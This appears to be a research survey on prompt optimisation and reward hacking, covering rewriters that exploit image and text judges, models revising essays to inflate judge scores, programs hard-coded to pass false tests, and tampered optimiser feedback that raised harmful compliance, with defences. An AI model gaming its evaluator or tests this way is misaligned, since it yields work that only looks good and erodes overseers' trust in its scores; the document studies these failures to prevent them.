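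Singhal and colleagues call such changes "prompt hacking". Their LLM judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of those from their own optimiser, but it also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised requests. They argue that the changes make responses worse in ways the checks miss, but they didn't measure this. A blind comparison of responses to the original and rewritten requests could test it.

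## What the rewriter gains from a description of the reward

TextGrad's "exactly 65" came from rewriting individual requests, which is most common in image generation. Image generation offers a fairly clean test of one kind of reward context, a written description of what the reward measures. In *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards*, Kim, Cha and colleagues ran the same optimiser with and without such a description, and it needed about twice as many candidate prompts to reach the same score without one. They then built RATTPO, an optimiser designed to recover the missing information from the scores.

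### The objective and its constraint

Call the user's request *p*₀. An image generator, *G*, turns a prompt *p* and some random noise, *ε*, into a picture, so the same prompt gives different pictures with different noise. A reward model, *R*, scores a picture against a text. The optimiser looks for the prompt *p*\* that satisfies:

*p*\* = argmax over *p* in *M*(*p*₀) of E[*R*(*G*(*p*, *ε*), *p*₀)]

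Here *M*(*p*₀) is the set of prompts that keep the meaning of the original request, and E is the average over the noise. The optimiser estimates this average from ten pictures per prompt. That estimate is a proxy reward, *Ĵ*(*p*) in the earlier notation.

The formula protects the user's meaning in two ways. Scoring the picture against *p*₀ instead of *p* penalises a change in meaning, but only if the reward model detects it. The restriction to *M*(*p*₀) should exclude the change even if the reward model misses it. But no part of the software works out which prompts belong to *M*(*p*₀). The restriction is a line in the rewriter's instructions, "Preserve the meaning of the original prompt", and the selection step doesn't check whether the rewriter followed it. (Enforcing it is a separate problem.)

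### The same optimiser with and without a description

The optimiser in the comparison is a version of OPRO. One round of it looks like this:

new candidates = Propose(*p*₀, best of *H*, *d*)

*Propose* is a call to a language model, *H* is the history of prompts and scores, and *d* is the reward description. The model reads the user's request, then the description, then the eight best prompts so far with their scores, and writes eight new candidates. Removing *d* changes nothing else in the procedure.

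Kim and colleagues wrote descriptions for three rewards:

- **ImageReward** is a model trained on human preferences between pictures. The description lists three criteria: the picture matches the text, objects look coherent and realistic, and the content is harmless.
- **DSG** (Davidsonian Scene Graph) turns the request into yes/no questions, such as whether there is a raccoon and whether it is holding a cane. A vision model answers them from the picture. The description explains the questions and warns that failing one can invalidate others that depend on it.
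- **LLMGrader** has a language model that can read images give each picture an overall score from 0 to 100. The description names its criteria, which include accuracy, creativity and visual quality.

GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the prompts, and SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator, made the images. There were 64 requests for each reward. The ImageReward and LLMGrader requests were very short, such as "A bird sits on a branch". The DSG requests were those from a larger set on which the generator had scored worst.

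The table gives average scores after 80 and 160 candidates per request. In the "paraphrases only" column, the language model rewords the request without reading any scores, and the system keeps the best-scoring version.

| Reward | Original request | Paraphrases only | Scored history | Scored history and description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.813 | 1.052 / 1.062 | 1.107 / 1.144 | 1.147 / 1.184 |
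| DSG | 0.475 | 0.621 / 0.617 | 0.615 / 0.619 | 0.633 / 0.649 |
| LLMGrader | 86.0 | 90.1 / 90.2 | 91.3 / 91.8 | 93.5 / 93.6 |

On ImageReward, 80 candidates with the description scored about as well as 160 without it. On the other two rewards, 80 candidates with the description beat 160 without it, so the description cut the number of candidates needed by more than half. Each candidate requires ten pictures, so 80 fewer candidates means 800 fewer pictures per request.

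At 160 candidates, the description accounted for less than a quarter of the gain on each reward. Without it, the optimiser still achieved 89% of the gain on ImageReward, 83% on DSG and 76% on LLMGrader. Paraphrasing alone achieved 67%, 82% and 55%, so most of the improvement came from trying many wordings and keeping the best, which requires no information about the reward beyond the scores used for selection. On DSG, showing the rewriter its scored history added almost nothing over paraphrasing.

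These are averages without error bars, and a difference of 0.03 on 64 requests is small. Still, the description helped on all three rewards at both budgets. Luck in the pictures is also unlikely to explain the gains, because the optimiser chose its prompts using one set of ten noise samples and the reported scores come from another ten. (The fresh pictures are also why the paraphrase score on DSG could fall slightly, from 0.621 to 0.617, as the search went on.)

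The DSG description also includes advice to form tentative explanations from the history, test focused changes to one uncertain part of the scene, and treat small score differences as noise. This search advice could help with almost any reward, so it may account for some of the 0.030 gain.

### Inferring the reward from scores

Describing the reward requires knowing it in advance. Kim and colleagues were interested in cases where nobody does, such as a service that adapts to each user's taste. Their method, RATTPO (Reward-Adaptive Test-Time Prompt Optimization), replaces the handwritten description with guesses that it revises every round.

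1. In the first round there is no history, so the language model writes eight paraphrases of the request.
2. The generator draws ten pictures from each candidate, and the reward model scores them. The prompts and their average scores go into the history.
3. The language model reads the 16 best and 16 worst prompts with their scores, and writes four different hypotheses about what might raise the score. (Early on, it has fewer prompts to compare.)
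4. Four separate calls each receive the original request, the eight best prompts and one hypothesis. Each call writes two new candidates.
5. The system scores the eight new candidates and returns to step 3. After 20 rounds, or 160 candidates, it returns the prompt with the highest score.

When ImageReward was the target and the request was "A car drives on a road", the hypotheses included giving the road an attractive natural setting and choosing consistent lighting and weather. The final prompt put a cream-coloured classic car on a sunlit Mediterranean road, with olive trees, lavender fields and distant villages. When DSG was the target and the request was for a raccoon holding both a cane and a garbage bag, a hypothesis was instead to make the two objects clearly visible and separate. The final prompt described a narrow cane in one paw and "a separate large black garbage bag".

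RATTPO's instructions call these notes hints, which is more accurate than "hypotheses". Each hint must name an aspect of the picture to specify, such as the lighting, but it may not prescribe details or wording, and it doesn't have to explain what the reward measures. RATTPO could therefore infer that a reward favours dramatic lighting without ever stating that it measures beauty. Because hints may not prescribe wording, they also shouldn't include an instruction to use a phrase that raises the score. Such a phrase could still spread, because every proposal call includes the eight best prompts.

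With 160 candidates, RATTPO scored 1.191 on ImageReward, 0.650 on DSG and 93.6 on LLMGrader, about the same as the optimiser with handwritten descriptions. With 80 candidates, it had already beaten the final score of every other method that received only scores. GEPA, one of those methods, usually works from written feedback. Given only scores, it reached 0.590 on DSG, a lower score than plain paraphrasing got. RATTPO makes more language-model calls per round but took less time to reach the other methods' final scores.

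The experiment with a fourth reward, ViPer, tests more directly whether RATTPO learns about the particular scorer. ViPer estimates how likely a person is to like a picture, based on eight pairs of pictures that the person has already compared. Kim and colleagues optimised ten requests for each of ten users, then scored the resulting pictures with the other nine users' versions of ViPer.

| Method | Gain for the target user | Average gain for the other nine |
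|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases only | +0.096 | +0.024 |
| Scored history | +0.124 | +0.023 |
| RATTPO | +0.197 | +0.021 |

RATTPO seems to have found something specific to each user's scorer, since prompts that were simply better should have produced a larger gain for the other users too. It is harder to tell whether it found the user's taste or an error in ViPer's estimate of that taste, because the users never rated the new pictures. An error shared by all ten versions of ViPer is an unlikely explanation, because exploiting it would probably have raised the other nine scores as well.

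### Which part of the inference helps

To test whether the hypotheses caused the gain, Kim and colleagues kept the rest of RATTPO fixed and replaced step 3 with other material. "Raw history" gave the proposal calls the same 32 prompts and scores without interpretation. "Critique without scores" had the language model criticise the best prompt of the last round without seeing its score. "Reflection" had it write notes on the scored prompts from the last round, with its notes from the previous three rounds as background. The scores are again for 80 and 160 candidates.

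| What replaces the hypotheses | DSG | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.615 / 0.619 | 1.107 / 1.144 |
| Raw history | 0.627 / 0.632 | 1.104 / 1.141 |
| Critique without scores | 0.614 / 0.623 | 1.133 / 1.179 |
| Reflection | 0.622 / 0.630 | 1.129 / 1.165 |
| Hypotheses (RATTPO) | 0.639 / 0.650 | 1.156 / 1.191 |

More data alone did little to improve results with ImageReward, so the rewriter apparently uses the evidence better once it is put into words. Kim and colleagues conclude that explicitly stating what the reward favours guides the search better than the alternatives.

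That conclusion is stronger for DSG than for ImageReward. On ImageReward, critiques written without scores, which could contain no new information about the reward, produced about three quarters of RATTPO's advantage at 160 candidates. They may have helped because the language model had already learned much of what makes a picture attractive, or because four different criticisms made the candidates more varied. On DSG, the same critiques produced only about an eighth of the advantage. A general sense of quality is probably less useful there, because the rewriter needs information about which object the generator keeps leaving out.

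The number of hypotheses mattered as well. The total stayed at eight candidates per round, so more hypotheses meant fewer candidates for each.

| Hypotheses per round | ImageReward, 160 candidates | DSG, 160 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.124 | 0.622 |
| 2 | 1.171 | 0.622 |
| 4 | 1.191 | 0.650 |
| 8 | 1.183 | 0.645 |

With a single hypothesis, RATTPO scored slightly lower on ImageReward than the same optimiser with none (1.124 against 1.144). The likely reason is that if all eight candidates follow one wrong hypothesis, the round is mostly wasted. A mistaken description from a developer could have the same effect for longer, because RATTPO replaces its hypotheses every round while a handwritten description stays in the instructions. The study didn't test an inaccurate description.

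Low-scoring prompts helped with inference but not with writing new prompts. When step 3 used only the best prompts, the final scores fell to 1.183 on ImageReward and 0.639 on DSG. When the proposal calls received the worst prompts too, the scores fell further, to 1.174 and 0.632. The language model needs to compare good prompts with bad ones to explain a score, but good examples seem more useful for writing the next prompt.

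RATTPO also beat the score-only version of OPRO with two other language models and with a second image generator, by 0.05 to 0.11 on ImageReward. None of these runs included a handwritten description, so they support the inference step but don't show whether the value of a description depends on the model.

### Additions learned for one reward and carried to another

A rewriter that gets no information about the current reward may make the kinds of changes it learned under an earlier one. For example, *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (Hao, Chi and colleagues, 2022) introduced Promptist, which turned "A rabbit is wearing a space suit" into the same sentence followed by "digital Art, Greg rutkowski, Trending cinematographic artstation". The user had not mentioned Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator, or ArtStation, a website where artists show their work.

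Promptist is a small language model, GPT-2, trained in two stages. First it imitated about 90,000 prompts that people had written for image generators. Reinforcement learning then adjusted it to raise this reward, along with a penalty for moving too far from the first stage:

reward = gain in aesthetic score + min(20 × similarity − 5.6, 0)

The aesthetic score comes from a model that predicts how attractive people will find a picture. The similarity score comes from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, here the user's original request. The similarity term is never positive. It lowers the reward when similarity is below 0.28, and a closer match above that threshold does not increase the reward.

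A rewriter can increase this reward by making pictures more beautiful but less relevant to the request. On requests from real users, Promptist raised the average aesthetic score from 5.47 to 6.26 and lowered the average similarity from 0.28 to 0.26. The drop in similarity lowers the reward by about 0.4 points, but the aesthetic gain raises it by about 0.8, so the reward increases overall. Hao and colleagues consider 0.26 relevant enough, and their annotators generally preferred the new pictures to those from the original requests. Very long rewrites sometimes gave pleasing but misleading pictures, particularly for short requests, so the researchers varied the maximum length during training.

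The artist names came from the human prompts used in the first stage, not from the reward. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that most of those prompts contained at least one artist name, which biased the model towards artwork and away from realistic photographs. Reinforcement learning then seems to have made the additions more uniform. In *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found less variety in Promptist's rewrites than in those of the model after the first stage alone.

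Yun and colleagues also collected Promptist's most common endings and pasted them onto requests without a rewriter. On plain requests, the pasted endings scored higher than Promptist on the reward above (0.75 vs. 0.65 for ordinary image captions, and 0.82 vs. 0.76 for short descriptions from ChatGPT). Promptist did better on two sets of requests closer to its training data, so it hadn't lost all ability to adapt.

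Hao and colleagues had also tried fixed tags and found them worse than Promptist. But they used common tags from human prompts, whereas Yun and colleagues used endings that Promptist had learned to add often. Reinforcement learning may therefore have found better endings than people had, even if Promptist then used them too often.

These additions aren't clearly reward hacking under Promptist's own reward, since people liked the pictures. They become a problem when the aim is to match the prompt. In *VisualPrompter*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied Promptist's rewrites to four image generators and measured DSG accuracy, a test of text-image agreement. Accuracy fell on all four, by 1.5 to 3.4 points, while the aesthetic score rose on all three generators for which they report one. They attribute the drop in accuracy to irrelevant keywords that don't fit the rest of the prompt. A second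 test of text-image agreement gave similar results on three generators but a small improvement on the fourth. *POET* (2025) also gives examples in which a rewriter tuned for aesthetics matched the request less well than a general one.

Kim and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because Promptist raised DSG in their test from 0.475 to 0.552, but the two tests used Promptist differently. Kim and colleagues had it write 16 versions of each request and kept the one with the highest DSG score, which could be an improvement even if Promptist's additions lower accuracy on average. They had also chosen requests with unusually low starting scores, which tend to rise somewhat on a second measurement.

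Promptist takes only the user's request as input, so a description of the current reward can't correct it. An optimiser that reads scores or a description could use them to stop adding "ArtStation" to prompts when the reward measures whether a raccoon is holding a garbage bag. But OPT2I, which is built for DSG and uses both a current reward and tailored instructions, also transferred poorly. It reached 0.643 on DSG but barely improved the other rewards. This is weak evidence about transfer, because OPT2I stops as soon as a prompt gets a perfect DSG score, and a simple request such as "A bird sits on a branch" may get one before any rewriting.

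### Checks on meaning and on other rewards

In the first of two checks relevant to reward hacking, Kim and colleagues had a language model that had not written the prompts compare each final prompt with the original request. The model looked for semantic drift in five elements: style, objects, attributes, numbers and relations between objects. It found none in RATTPO's prompts. On the DSG requests, it found drift in 7.8% to 15.6% of Promptist's prompts, depending on the element. In the raccoon example, Promptist kept the top hat and cane, dropped the garbage bag and added "Trending on artstation".

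RATTPO's 0.0% drift is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about the effect of describing the reward. The same optimiser also had no drift with a handwritten description, and without a description it had drift in only one element of one prompt. Nearly all the methods that used a modern language model had drift between 0% and 3.1%, so the instruction to preserve meaning may be enough to prevent obvious changes. With only 64 requests per reward, a result of zero is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.6%.

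The check counted only content that a rewrite removed or contradicted. The Mediterranean road passes because a car still drives on a road, but a user who had imagined a city street would not get the scene they wanted. Kim and colleagues conclude that RATTPO does not gain "by changing what the prompt depicts", which is true only if added scenery doesn't count as a change. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) sets a stricter standard, that a rewriter should translate a request rather than enhance it. It criticizes many rewriters for adding redundant or invented details that drift from the user's intent.

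For the second check, Kim and colleagues scored RATTPO's pictures with rewards that the search had not used. Pictures optimised for ImageReward also improved on HPSv2.1, another model of human preferences, from 0.260 to 0.279. For DSG, they kept the questions and changed the vision model that answered them. The score rose from 0.504 to 0.635 with the new model, compared with a rise from 0.475 to 0.650 with the original.

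About three quarters of the DSG gain therefore remained after the change of model. The missing quarter isn't necessarily due to exploitation, since roughly two thirds of it comes from the lower starting score under the original model, which Kim and colleagues had used to pick low-scoring requests. Only 0.015 comes from the difference in final scores. This is good evidence that RATTPO wasn't mainly exploiting the quirks of one vision model, although changing the model can't reveal omissions in the questions, which stayed the same.

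The ImageReward check is weaker because two preference models can miss the same flaws. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, collected 202 pairs of pictures in which one picture had a visible flaw, such as a distorted object or a duplicated limb. ImageReward scored the unflawed picture higher in 133 pairs. HPS, from the same family as HPSv2.1, did so in only 108, little better than chance. Both scores could therefore rise while the pictures became more distorted. Hong and colleagues saw such distortions with every reward they used to train an image generator's weights. A prompt optimiser leaves the generator unchanged, so it may produce fewer of them, but Kim and colleagues report no human ratings that would test this.

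### Search efficiency and exploitation

Neither check compared how often optimisation led to reward hacking with and without a description. The held-out rewards covered only RATTPO, and the main comparison used the target reward. The finding that a description halves the search is therefore about how quickly the proxy reward rises. A faster search is an advantage if the proxy is good.

A handwritten description of the reward and one inferred from scores may also have different effects when the proxy is flawed, even if they raise the proxy score equally fast. The handwritten description of ImageReward included an instruction to avoid malformed objects, yet ImageReward scored the flawed picture higher in 62 of the 202 pairs that Hong and colleagues collected. The description matched the designers' intention more closely than the model's behaviour, so following it might have discouraged some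 exploits. RATTPO's hypotheses, by contrast, come from the scores, which include the model's mistakes.

Suppose the vision model behind DSG wrongly answered yes whenever an object's name appeared in the picture as text. An optimiser with no guidance might include a written label in one candidate out of 200, which would give it about a 55% chance of trying at least one in a full search of 160. But if a few high-scoring prompts happened to include signs, RATTPO could generate a hint to specify any signs or labels in the scene, which its rules allow. Two of the next eight candidates would follow that hint. The hint would be a correct guess about the reward, and it would lead the search to the vision model's error much sooner.

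## When information about the reward makes exploitation easier

Information about the reward can lead a rewriter towards an evaluator's mistakes or away from them, depending on what the information describes and whether it is complete, clear and true.

### Four properties of reward information

Suppose an online shop has a chat assistant that answers refund requests. An optimiser rewrites the assistant's system prompt, and an LLM judge grades the replies. The shop wants the replies to tell customers whether they can have a refund and what to do next. The judge rewards replies that do this, but it also gives extra marks to any reply that opens with an apology.

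The rewriter could receive any of the statements below. The two statements in each row differ mainly in one property.

| Property | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the goal or the scorer | "Customers need to know whether they can have a refund" | "Replies that open with an apology get higher marks" |
| Complete or incomplete | "State the decision, and never promise a refund that the policy forbids" | "State the decision" |
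| Unambiguous or ambiguous | "Explain how the returns policy applies to this order" | "Mention the returns policy" |
| True or false | "Customers have 30 days to return an item" | "Customers have 60 days to return an item" |

The statement about apologies is clear and true, but a rewriter that reads it will probably exploit it by telling the assistant to apologise every time, even when the customer has made the mistake. The statement about what customers need gives the rewriter a reason to add the refund rules but not an apology. Many real rubrics mix the two kinds of information. For example, "Apologises for the inconvenience (2 points)" describes both how the shop wants its assistant to behave and how the judge will mark it.

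Incomplete information about the reward leaves room for harmful shortcuts. If the rewriter knows only that replies must state a decision, it may tell the assistant to approve every request, which produces clear decisions and happy customers. A better judge won't necessarily prevent this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges preferred a trained model to the original when they applied a rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the original when they compared answers without it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised a model's coverage of the rubric by 5 points, but its score for appropriateness, which the training reward left out, fell by 28. The trained model also wrote four times as much. Both papers trained model weights, so they show that an incomplete rubric can be exploited, but not how often a prompt rewriter would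 do so.

An answer can meet an ambiguous criterion without doing what the criterion's author meant. For example, the assistant can "mention the returns policy" by pasting a link to it at the end of every reply.

The damage from false information depends on whether the score penalizes it. If the rewriter writes into the prompt that customers have 60 days, but the judge uses the correct figure of 30, the new prompt will score lower and the loop will probably discard it. If the judge also uses 60, the loop will keep the mistake.

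Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, give some idea of which faults matter most. They had language models write tasks and rubrics in medicine, law, finance and science, and trained other models on them. They then collected 12,147 cases in which the answer with the highest rubric score lost to a lower-scoring answer in a comparison that ignored the rubric.

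In about a third of these cases, the high-scoring answer contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalised. One business report treated an entire market as the firm's own revenue and recommended immediate entry, yet it scored 0.68, while the better answer scored 0.32. Another 29% of the cases were due to loosely worded criteria, such as one met by any answer that "mentions in some way" a topic. In 14%, the answer key was wrong, out of date or limited to one of several defensible conventions. At most 1% were due to criteria that left out some useful content.

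A language model sorted the cases, all of which were already failures, so the percentages don't show how often rubrics fail. But they suggest that the shop would gain more from a rule against forbidden promises than from adding another item that replies should mention.

### Why information about the goal should help

A rewriter that receives only scores has to infer why some replies did better. If the best three happened to be long and formal, it may add an instruction to write long, formal replies. A rewriter that also receives the shop's goal can detect that those three replies got the refund decision right and write an instruction about refund decisions instead.

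Knowing the goal may also keep a rewriter from deleting useful instructions. A rule about refunds on personalised goods looks unnecessary if none of the current test cases involves them. A rewriter that knows the assistant must handle every kind of order has a reason to keep the rule.

Describing the reward may also help by speeding up the search. In the image experiments, a description roughly halved the number of candidates the optimiser needed. If the rewriter soon finds a prompt that gets most refund decisions right, an otherwise poor prompt that merely adds an apology is less likely to win.

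But goal information affects only which prompts the rewriter proposes, and the loop still chooses which ones to keep by their score. A prompt with the correct refund rules and an apology will tend to score higher than one with the rules alone, so once any candidate includes an apology, the loop is likely to keep it. A good description of the goal therefore makes accidental exploits rarer among the candidates but doesn't reduce the reward they earn.

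### Why details of the scorer could hurt

A rewriter that knows about the apology bonus can exploit it without first discovering it by accident. Dai and colleagues come close to testing how much this knowledge helps. Before training on a task, they gave a model the rubric and told it to meet as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model wrote an honest answer without seeing the rubric. By their standard, nearly 99% of the model-written rubrics were hackable.

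That standard is strict, because a rubric counts as hackable unless the honest answer outscores the useless one by at least 0.20. But on tasks whose rubrics Dai and colleagues later repaired, the useless answers initially scored 0.43 higher on average than the honest ones in one main setting, where meeting every positive criterion earns 1.

The experiment changed two things at once, though. The adversary had both the rubric and instructions to cheat, while the honest writer had neither. Adding a third writer, with the rubric and instructions to write a good answer, would show how much the rubric contributes by itself. An ordinary prompt rewriter is closer to that third writer, since nobody tells it to make the output useless.

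Developers differ in how much they disclose about the reward. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a GEPA set-up in which the written feedback names each part of the reward and includes the judge's reasons for its marks on the weakest citations. *OptiArena* (2026), a test in which language models improve game-playing programs, discloses less. The model receives a summary of crashes, illegal moves, win rates and thinking times, but doesn't see the evaluator's reference programs or hidden opening positions. The summary mostly describes how well the program plays, which is what the developer cares about.

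The two kinds of information are harder to separate when a judge grades prose. The comment "The source does not support this claim" describes a fault in the work, while "the explanation lacks the standard term" may describe only the judge's taste. A judge's written reasons can contain both kinds, and the rewriter can't reliably tell them apart.

### Would hiding the scorer prevent exploits?

One proposal is to tell the rewriter the goal but withhold the details of the scorer. This may not prevent exploitation, because the contract system's optimiser found the vocabulary its judge rewarded without a record that pointed to it. That system doesn't fully test the proposal, since one of its models read the judge's verdicts on failing cases, but a loop that selects by score can find what the judge rewards without such clues.

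Hiding the scorer from the rewriter offers some protection against strange exploits but very little against those that resemble ordinary good practice. Suppose a rewriter that knows nothing about the apology bonus still adds an apology to 5% of its prompts, because apologies are common in customer service. With eight candidates per round, the chance that at least one contains an apology is about 34% in the first round and about 98% within ten rounds, so hiding the scorer delays this exploit by only a few rounds. If the judge instead rewarded some odd phrase that appeared in one candidate in a thousand, the chance of the rewriter producing it within ten rounds would be about 8%.

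A coding experiment shows that a search may need little information to exploit a reward. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote small Python programs in 12 rounds of eight, with the best two programs from each round seeding the next. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The search had no access to the correct answers or to a separate set of hidden tests.

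One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. The winning program also merged intervals that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge described what the responsible line did and praised it as correct. Across two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

The problem was present from the first round, so these numbers did not depend on a determined search for errors the judge would miss. Sonnet often made the mistake naturally, and Opus was prone to it too, solving the same task in only one of three attempts. The search only had to preserve a mistake that was already common, as with proxy B in Wahi's five-output example.

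Gozel also ran the search with a smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved the task in all three attempts. With this judge, only 4 of 96 programs scored well while failing the hidden tests. That was a single run on one task, and the search selected programs instead of prompts. Still, the search had the same kind of information with both judges and went wrong far less often with Haiku, so the judge's errors seem to have mattered much more here than any secrecy about how it worked.

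Hiding the scorer can also cause avoidable failures. If the shop's chat window cuts replies off at 500 characters, a rewriter that isn't told this may produce a prompt that fails because its replies are too long. Similarly, one of Wahi's optimisers asked for a list and crashed a scoring script written for a single object. It makes sense to disclose any scoring requirement that a good reply would have to meet anyway.

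The apology bonus has no such use, but a developer who knows to hide it can remove it from the judge instead. A flaw that nobody knows about is more dangerous, and no one can selectively withhold information about it. The developer could withhold the whole rubric and all the judge's comments, but that would also withhold the information they contain about the goal.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a related method for training model weights. As *RubricArmor* describes it, the method leaves out a random subset of the criteria at every step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. This changes the score itself as well as what the model knows about it. It could weaken an exploit that depends on one badly worded criterion. It would probably do less about a judge that marks apologetic replies more generously on every criterion, because those replies would still get higher marks on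 the remaining criteria.

### Feedback loops that leave the weights alone

In-context reward hacking is when a model comes to exploit its evaluator by responding to feedback, with no change to its weights. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example, using the same language model as both author and judge to revise 23 real college application essays. The judge scored each essay and suggested changes, the author revised it, and the two repeated this five times.

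The author, the judge and the human raters all used the same rubric, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. That fits the idea that ambiguity matters, since people can agree on a misplaced comma more easily than on whether an essay has depth. Disclosing the rubric didn't prevent the problem, but every run included it, so the study can't show whether disclosure made things better or worse.

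Pan and colleagues varied how much of the conversation each role could see, showing the author and the judge either one or three earlier rounds each. When both saw the same number of rounds, the judge clearly overrated the essays, and did so more with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the overrating was not statistically significant, but with only 23 essays in each condition, that doesn't prove it had disappeared.

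They suggest that the author and the judge misread the rubric in the same way because they share a history, and that using the same model for both contributes. Another of their results makes this less convincing. A copy of the judge that saw one essay at a time, and none of the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. If the essays had only exploited flaws in how the model judges essays, this copy should have overrated them too. It seems more likely that the conversation inflated the scores, perhaps because the judge could see the author following its advice.

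Many prompt optimisers grade each output in a fresh call, which should avoid that kind of inflation. An optimiser that keeps a running conversation with its judge would be more exposed to it. The effect may also depend on the model. With GPT-4, the judge still gave higher scores than people did, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

Pan and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work in which a model revised tweets to get more engagement and the tweets became more toxic. The problem there was that engagement scores don't measure toxicity, whereas in the essay experiment the people and the judge were supposed to measure the same thing.

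### Incorrect feedback

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when feedback about the goal is false. It used 184 programming problems, each with four public tests, and swapped the expected outputs of two of those tests. The model wrote a program, saw one public test it had failed, and could revise the program up to eight times. A separate set of correct, hidden tests measured whether the program worked.

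This set-up especially hurts a model's accuracy when its first program is correct. Such a program fails only the two faulty tests, so every error report the model receives is false. GPT-5 (2025) solved 82.4% of the problems initially but only 71.4% after one revision. Its accuracy then fluctuated, ending at 78.1%, because it tended to change a program to pass a faulty test and then undo the change when a correct test failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) fell from 68.9% to 51.2% over the eight revisions, although it improved when all the tests were correct.

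In one example, a model received false feedback that a program for checking prime numbers should return "True" for 0. The model added a special case for 0, with a comment saying that this was "per feedback". Such hard-coding was fairly rare for most of the models. More often, the model decided that it had misunderstood the problem and began to solve a different one.

Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking, and it fits the wider definition, since a program can pass more of the public tests while getting worse. But the models weren't obviously trying to exploit the tests. Programmers normally trust a test's expected output, and a model that does the same is acting on bad information about the task. The tax rules in Wahi's compliance prompt disappeared for much the same reason.

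These losses seem to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which wrong answers did little harm to optimised prompts. The results probably differ partly because a false test directly affects the one program being revised, whereas a prompt optimiser often turns its feedback into general advice, and partly because Chen and colleagues' procedure always continues from the new program, while most prompt optimisers can keep the old prompt if the new one scores lower. That protection fails if the same false labels also determine the score. In the refund example, a single test case that wrongly marks a refund after 45 days as correct might not change the prompt, but several could lead the rewriter to treat 60 days as the limit.

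Training can make a model more sceptical of feedback. Ordinary reinforcement learning on programming problems raised the number of hacking cases for a small model, Qwen3 8B, from 229 to 855. Part of that rise may come from better programming, because only a program that passes the correct public tests can count as a case. When Chen and colleagues added examples with false feedback to the training, the number fell to 85. The model's accuracy then rose by 2.8 points over eight revisions, whereas previously it had fallen by 5.5. It did worse on a separate benchmark with correct feedback, which they interpret as a sign of excessive caution, but the difference was only about half a point.

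### Manipulated feedback

Feedback can also be wrong because somebody has tampered with it. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared manipulating a prompt optimiser's feedback with manipulating the user queries it learns from. They measured how often the resulting assistant complied with harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark. Manipulated feedback did more harm, raising this rate by up to 48 percentage points. Harmful queries alone did not raise it in the main set-up.

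The 0.48 figure is for the worst prompt from 50 steps of optimisation, so a developer who stopped at another step might have got a safer one. Zhao and colleagues chose this measure because nobody knows in advance when an optimiser will stop. A second optimiser gave a similar increase of 0.45.

The optimiser had instructions to make the assistant more helpful, but when the manipulated scores rewarded something else, it followed the scores. Describing the goal correctly therefore did not protect against bad scores.

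The choice of an honest score also mattered. With the default helpfulness score, the assistant became slightly safer, although the optimiser had no instruction to improve safety. With two other scores, which Zhao and colleagues chose to separate helpfulness from harmlessness, compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.16 and 0.18. Apparently, only the default score rewarded some caution. As with the missing rule against forbidden refunds, the optimiser neglected a requirement that its score left out.

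Zhao and colleagues propose a simple defence: marking where each user query begins and ends so that the optimiser can distinguish the query from genuine feedback. This reduced the increase in harmful compliance from 0.23 to 0.07 against the attack they designed it for, without lowering the helpfulness score. The defence can't help when the source of the scores is compromised. For that case they suggest comparing several independent measures and investigating large disagreements, but they didn't test the idea.

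### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the information a prompt rewriter has about the reward and then measures how often it exploits the reward. Searches of arXiv in October 2026 found no such experiment, though one may exist elsewhere or under a different name.

In such an experiment, researchers could build the refund assistant's apology bonus into the judge and run the same optimiser with scores alone, with a description of the goal, with a description of the scorer, and with both. They would count how many of the final prompts require an apology, and have people check the refund decisions without knowing which prompt produced them. *Rubric Dropout* uses a check that takes less work. A stronger judge from another model family grades the same answers, and the researchers count the criteria that only the original judge marks as satisfied. The paper acknowledges that the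 stronger judge can be wrong too.

A description also makes the search faster, which complicates the comparison. If a rewriter with a description exploits the judge more, the cause could be that its search has progressed further, rather than the content of the description. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing prompts at the same proxy score as well as after the same number of candidates.

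They would also need many runs, because each produces only one final prompt. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in exploitation from 30% of runs to 60%, they would need about 42 runs for each kind of information. Han and Kim, by comparison, ran each of their optimisers three times per task.

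## Making the reward signal richer

Hiding the refund judge's apology bonus from the rewriter only delays the exploit, so developers also need to fix the score itself. They can add criteria, improve the judge, use several judges, or add terms to the reward. These changes block some exploits but can create new ones.

### More criteria

Adding a criterion can cover a requirement that the score leaves out. If the refund judge also marks whether a reply follows the returns policy, a prompt that approves every refund will lose points. But the total score can still rise when one criterion gets worse. Suppose the judge gives up to five points each for the decision and the tone. A rewrite that raises the tone mark from 3 to 5 but lowers the decision mark from 4 to 3 gains a point overall, so the loop keeps it.

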